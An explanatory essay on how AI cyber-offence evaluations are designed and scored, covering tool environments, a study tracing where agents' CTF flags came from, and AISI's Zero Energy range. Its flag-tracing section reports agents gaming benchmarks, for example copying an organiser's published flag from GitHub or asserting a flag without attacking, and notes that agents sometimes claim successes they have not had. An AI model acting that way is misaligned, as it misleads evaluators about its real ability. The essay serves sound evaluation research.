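Evaluators disagree about which environment to use for the score they report. Some want the strongest tools because a government deciding whether a model needs more safeguards wants to know what an attacker could do with it, and attackers don't limit themselves to a bare shell. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis of the 2025 espionage campaign by a company that tests AI models for security risks, concludes that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools and the right harness can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team. Those tools are mostly free, so a test without them leaves out something that almost any attacker could add. AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, before the July incident led it to tighten the rules.

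Supporters of strong tools can also point out that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a test overstates the risk, a developer may unnecessarily delay or restrict a release. If it understates the risk, the developer may release a dangerous model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Someone can always build a stronger toolkit, so the score measures only what the model could do with the best tools the evaluator thought of. A very capable toolkit can also hide differences between models, as the Incalmo experiments suggest.

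Those who prefer a fixed minimal environment mainly want to know how models change over time. Suppose an evaluator tests an old model with 2025 tools and a new model with 2026 tools, and the score rises from 20% to 50%. The two missing combinations would show where the gain came from. These numbers are also invented:

| | 2025 tools | 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% |
| New model | 35% | 50% |

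With 2025 tools, the new model is 15 points better than the old one. With 2026 tools, it is only 10 points better, because the new tools help the old model more. An evaluator who keeps the tools fixed gets a clear answer about the model, but the answer still depends on which tools those are. This is true even with a bare shell, where the score measures how well the model works with few programs, including how well it writes its own.

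Fixed environments have made useful comparisons possible because every model faces the same obstacles. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators ran several models on one range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts alone suggest.

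Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of attacks on real phones, databases and other systems, and makes a good case for keeping the set-up fixed. Each challenge specifies the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget, but lets the agent choose how to attack. Irregular contrasts this with looking for flaws in the wild, where results depend partly on the tools, the operator's set-up and luck.

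An evaluator could also keep the environment fixed by freezing the package versions of a full Kali system and using it for years, but in a minimal environment, less of the score depends on the evaluator's choice of programs. Even a frozen environment can get easier as people publish the flaws in it, so Irregular compares models only if they ran at the same time on the same dated version of its benchmark. To compare models over several years under that rule, an evaluator would have to rerun the old ones alongside the new.

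Testing a model with strong tools shows how much someone could do with it now, while testing with a fixed minimal set shows how much models have improved at working with little help. Decisions about safeguards depend on the first result, so a developer who cites only a bare-shell score has not shown that the model is safe. Running both tests takes more resources, but it also shows how much the score depends on tools, which indicates how much the risk could grow if better tools appeared.

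### Where the flags came from

A solve rate can also include solutions that involved no attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, from August 2026, measured how often this happens. It tested three models from American developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max). The models made 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and Intercode. All six ran in the same harness, and any attempt that cost more than $3 counted as failed.

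The researchers divided each log into steps, each with an action and its output. They located the first appearance of the flag and noted whether it came from the target, an outside source or the tested model's reasoning. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, separately judged which step, if any, was the first genuine attack on the target. A flag counted as backed by an attack if it came from the target after such a step. People reviewed cases where the flag appeared only in the tested model's reasoning.

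According to Claude's judgements, the agents obtained their 1,056 flags in these ways:

| Route to the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out on the target | about 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read from the target without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

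The last three rows make up the 16.2% that the study calls unsupported. Most of these flags were exposed, for example in a file that the agent could read. Memorised and published answers were much rarer, although they get more attention as a threat to benchmarks. The flags that models worked out in their reasoning show skill, since a model may solve a simple cipher without running anything. So between 73% and 84% of the flags are evidence of skill, depending on whether the flags worked out in reasoning are counted.

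The judges made some mistakes. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 flags without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the flags judged genuine solves and 86.7% of those judged to lack an attack. If the same error rates held for all the flags, the share backed by an attack would fall by about three points, to 70%.

Counting only attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The study reports these figures as percentages, but they must be points because the stricter rule removes 27% of all flags. The drop was similar for every model, but the ranking changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders. This could happen if several models had nearly equal scores, because a five-point difference in the drop could then reverse their order. A ranking of six closely matched models is therefore weak evidence of which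 is most skilled.

The share of solutions not backed by an attack depended more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of challenges, and 31.0% on Cybench, even though Cybench had the lowest success rate. A hard benchmark can therefore still credit many solutions that aren't backed by an attack. Different models also solved the same challenge in different ways. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had solutions of both kinds, so removing a few bad challenges would not fix the problem.

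Network restrictions can lead an agent to obtain the correct flag without attacking anything. On one Intercode task, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program, but the connection failed. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. On a Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target but could reach GitHub, where it found the organisers' solution and copied the flag. Both runs counted as successes.

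More access can have the same effect. The study cites CTFusion, a benchmark based on live competitions, where web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the flags came from public solutions, so treating the whole 11.5-point gain as tool dependence would count copied answers as a benefit of better tools.

An evaluator can avoid this by splitting tool dependence into two parts:

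> D = change in supported solves + change in unsupported solves

Suppose that more tools raise a score from 30% to 45%. If supported solves rise from 27% to 33% and unsupported ones from 3% to 12%, then only 6 of the 15 points show that the tools helped the agent attack. The other 9 come from easier access to answers. (These numbers are invented too.)

Even a supported solve doesn't establish that the agent used the intended skill. The researchers had no reference solutions, so they counted any genuine attack. Half of the solved runs in Koyalwar's audit departed from the intended route. An unintended attack may take as much skill as the intended one, but it is evidence of a different skill.

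### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weakness in earlier ranges for the agent to find, but did not plant one in this range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

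*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each agent started on a Kali machine connected to the simulated network, with no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that internet access was off throughout, so the agents could not download tools or look up solutions. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

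| | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The true success rates could be as low as 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra, by the exact method used earlier for small samples. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or a different prompt, so its failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

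The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges.

A misconfigured router made the task easier by letting agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the agents effectively started with an attacker's foothold. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. The range had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to attacks, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because of technical problems.

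AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. It also says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. It had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Since a new range takes months to build, evaluators may struggle to keep any test hard enough to distinguish the best models.

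Results for the same models vary widely with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, a gap of 6 points compared with 100 points on Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, because the targets were different and the router error had weakened Zero Energy's defences.

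### Whether tools still matter at this level

The Zero Energy results don't measure either Astra model's tool dependence, because all the reported runs started on Kali. They show that neither model needed to download anything. They also suggest that installed tools were not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

Removing tools should lower scores less for models that can build their own. But the Astra models also repaired tools, so existing programs may still have been useful to them, since fixing a program that mostly works is usually faster than writing a replacement from scratch.

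If either model also solved Zero Energy every time with a bare shell, its tool dependence would be zero by the definition above, even if it took longer and cost more without the full tools. Models with equal solve rates can differ widely in both. The two Astra models did, for example, with the older one taking 2.8 times as long and costing 2.6 times as much. For models this capable, evaluators should also compare the median time and cost with and without the full tools.

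Slower runs can fail if the harness has a time limit. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs took 42.6 hours or more, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped most of them, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished. Removing tools could also cause runs to hit the limit if it slowed a model down. Slower attacks might also give a real security team more time to notice them, though Zero Energy had no such team.

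Tool supply probably affects the Astra models' success on a target like Zero Energy less than it affected older models' success on easier networks. It could still decide whether the Astra models succeed on harder targets, where they sometimes fail. Testing the effect on Zero Energy with twelve bare-shell runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the model's median cost per run, or $4,000 if the lack of tools doubled the cost.

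### What an evaluation should record

Evaluators need to record the installed programs and their versions because the name of an operating system isn't enough to identify them. Meta's *Autonomous uplift*, the documentation for a 2024 test, is a useful model because it names the Kali release, the exact machine image and the package of default tools. A full list of package versions would be better, since an update can change a program's options or fix the flaw that a task depends on. Without that list, other researchers can't rebuild the environment to test a later model.

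The network rules determine which tools and answers an agent can reach. Meta documents that the attacking machine had internet access for downloading tools. Evaluators should also check what the agent could actually reach, because it may differ from the plan, as it did with Zero Energy's router. The best network design depends on the question, but any score is hard to interpret if readers don't know which design the evaluator used.

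Installation attempts show shortages that a list of programs doesn't. If an agent fails to install a program and then fails the task, the environment may be part of the reason. If the installation works and the agent solves the task, its success depends partly on being able to get the tool, and it may score lower in a later test without a network. The record should include the time spent on each attempt and whether the agent later used the program.

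A log of commands should include their outputs, because a program's name doesn't show whether it worked. AFCEA, an association for defence technology specialists, describes a test in which a tool supplied by the researchers failed and Claude used another known method. A count of successful tasks would have shown neither the faulty tool nor the model's ability to work around it. Evaluators also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, since agents sometimes claim successes they haven't had. Booz Allen bases its scores on network traffic and computer logs for this reason.

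Much of an agent's work can happen inside the scripts it writes. In the flag-tracing study, writing a script to solve the challenge was the most common activity at the attack stage, accounting for 40% of the steps. A researcher who has the script can tell whether the agent called an installed program, replaced a missing one or did something no existing program does.

Evaluators should count refusals separately from other failures. If an agent makes 100 attempts, solves 40 and refuses 20, its solve rate is 40% for someone using the model normally and 50% among the attempts it didn't refuse. For an attacker who got around the safeguards, the rate could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how the refused attempts would have gone. Evaluators should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on, because results like those from Zero Energy don't describe the public version of a model.

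The route to each solve is the most laborious item to record, and the flag-tracing study found no easier substitute. The researchers tried to identify unsupported solves from keywords in the command that first displayed the flag. This method was nearly useless because it marked 29.0% of unsupported solves and 28.2% of those backed by an attack. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or a lucky look at an exposed file, and a reviewer can only tell which from the steps before it.

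Evaluators can build the environment so that the route is easier to trace. In one of Irregular's phone challenges, the agent starts with access only to the browser, which has no legitimate way to learn what other apps are installed. Irregular puts an app with a unique name on the phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the final goal. When such markers can't show how an agent solved a challenge, someone has to read the transcript, starting with the solves that would move a model across a risk threshold.
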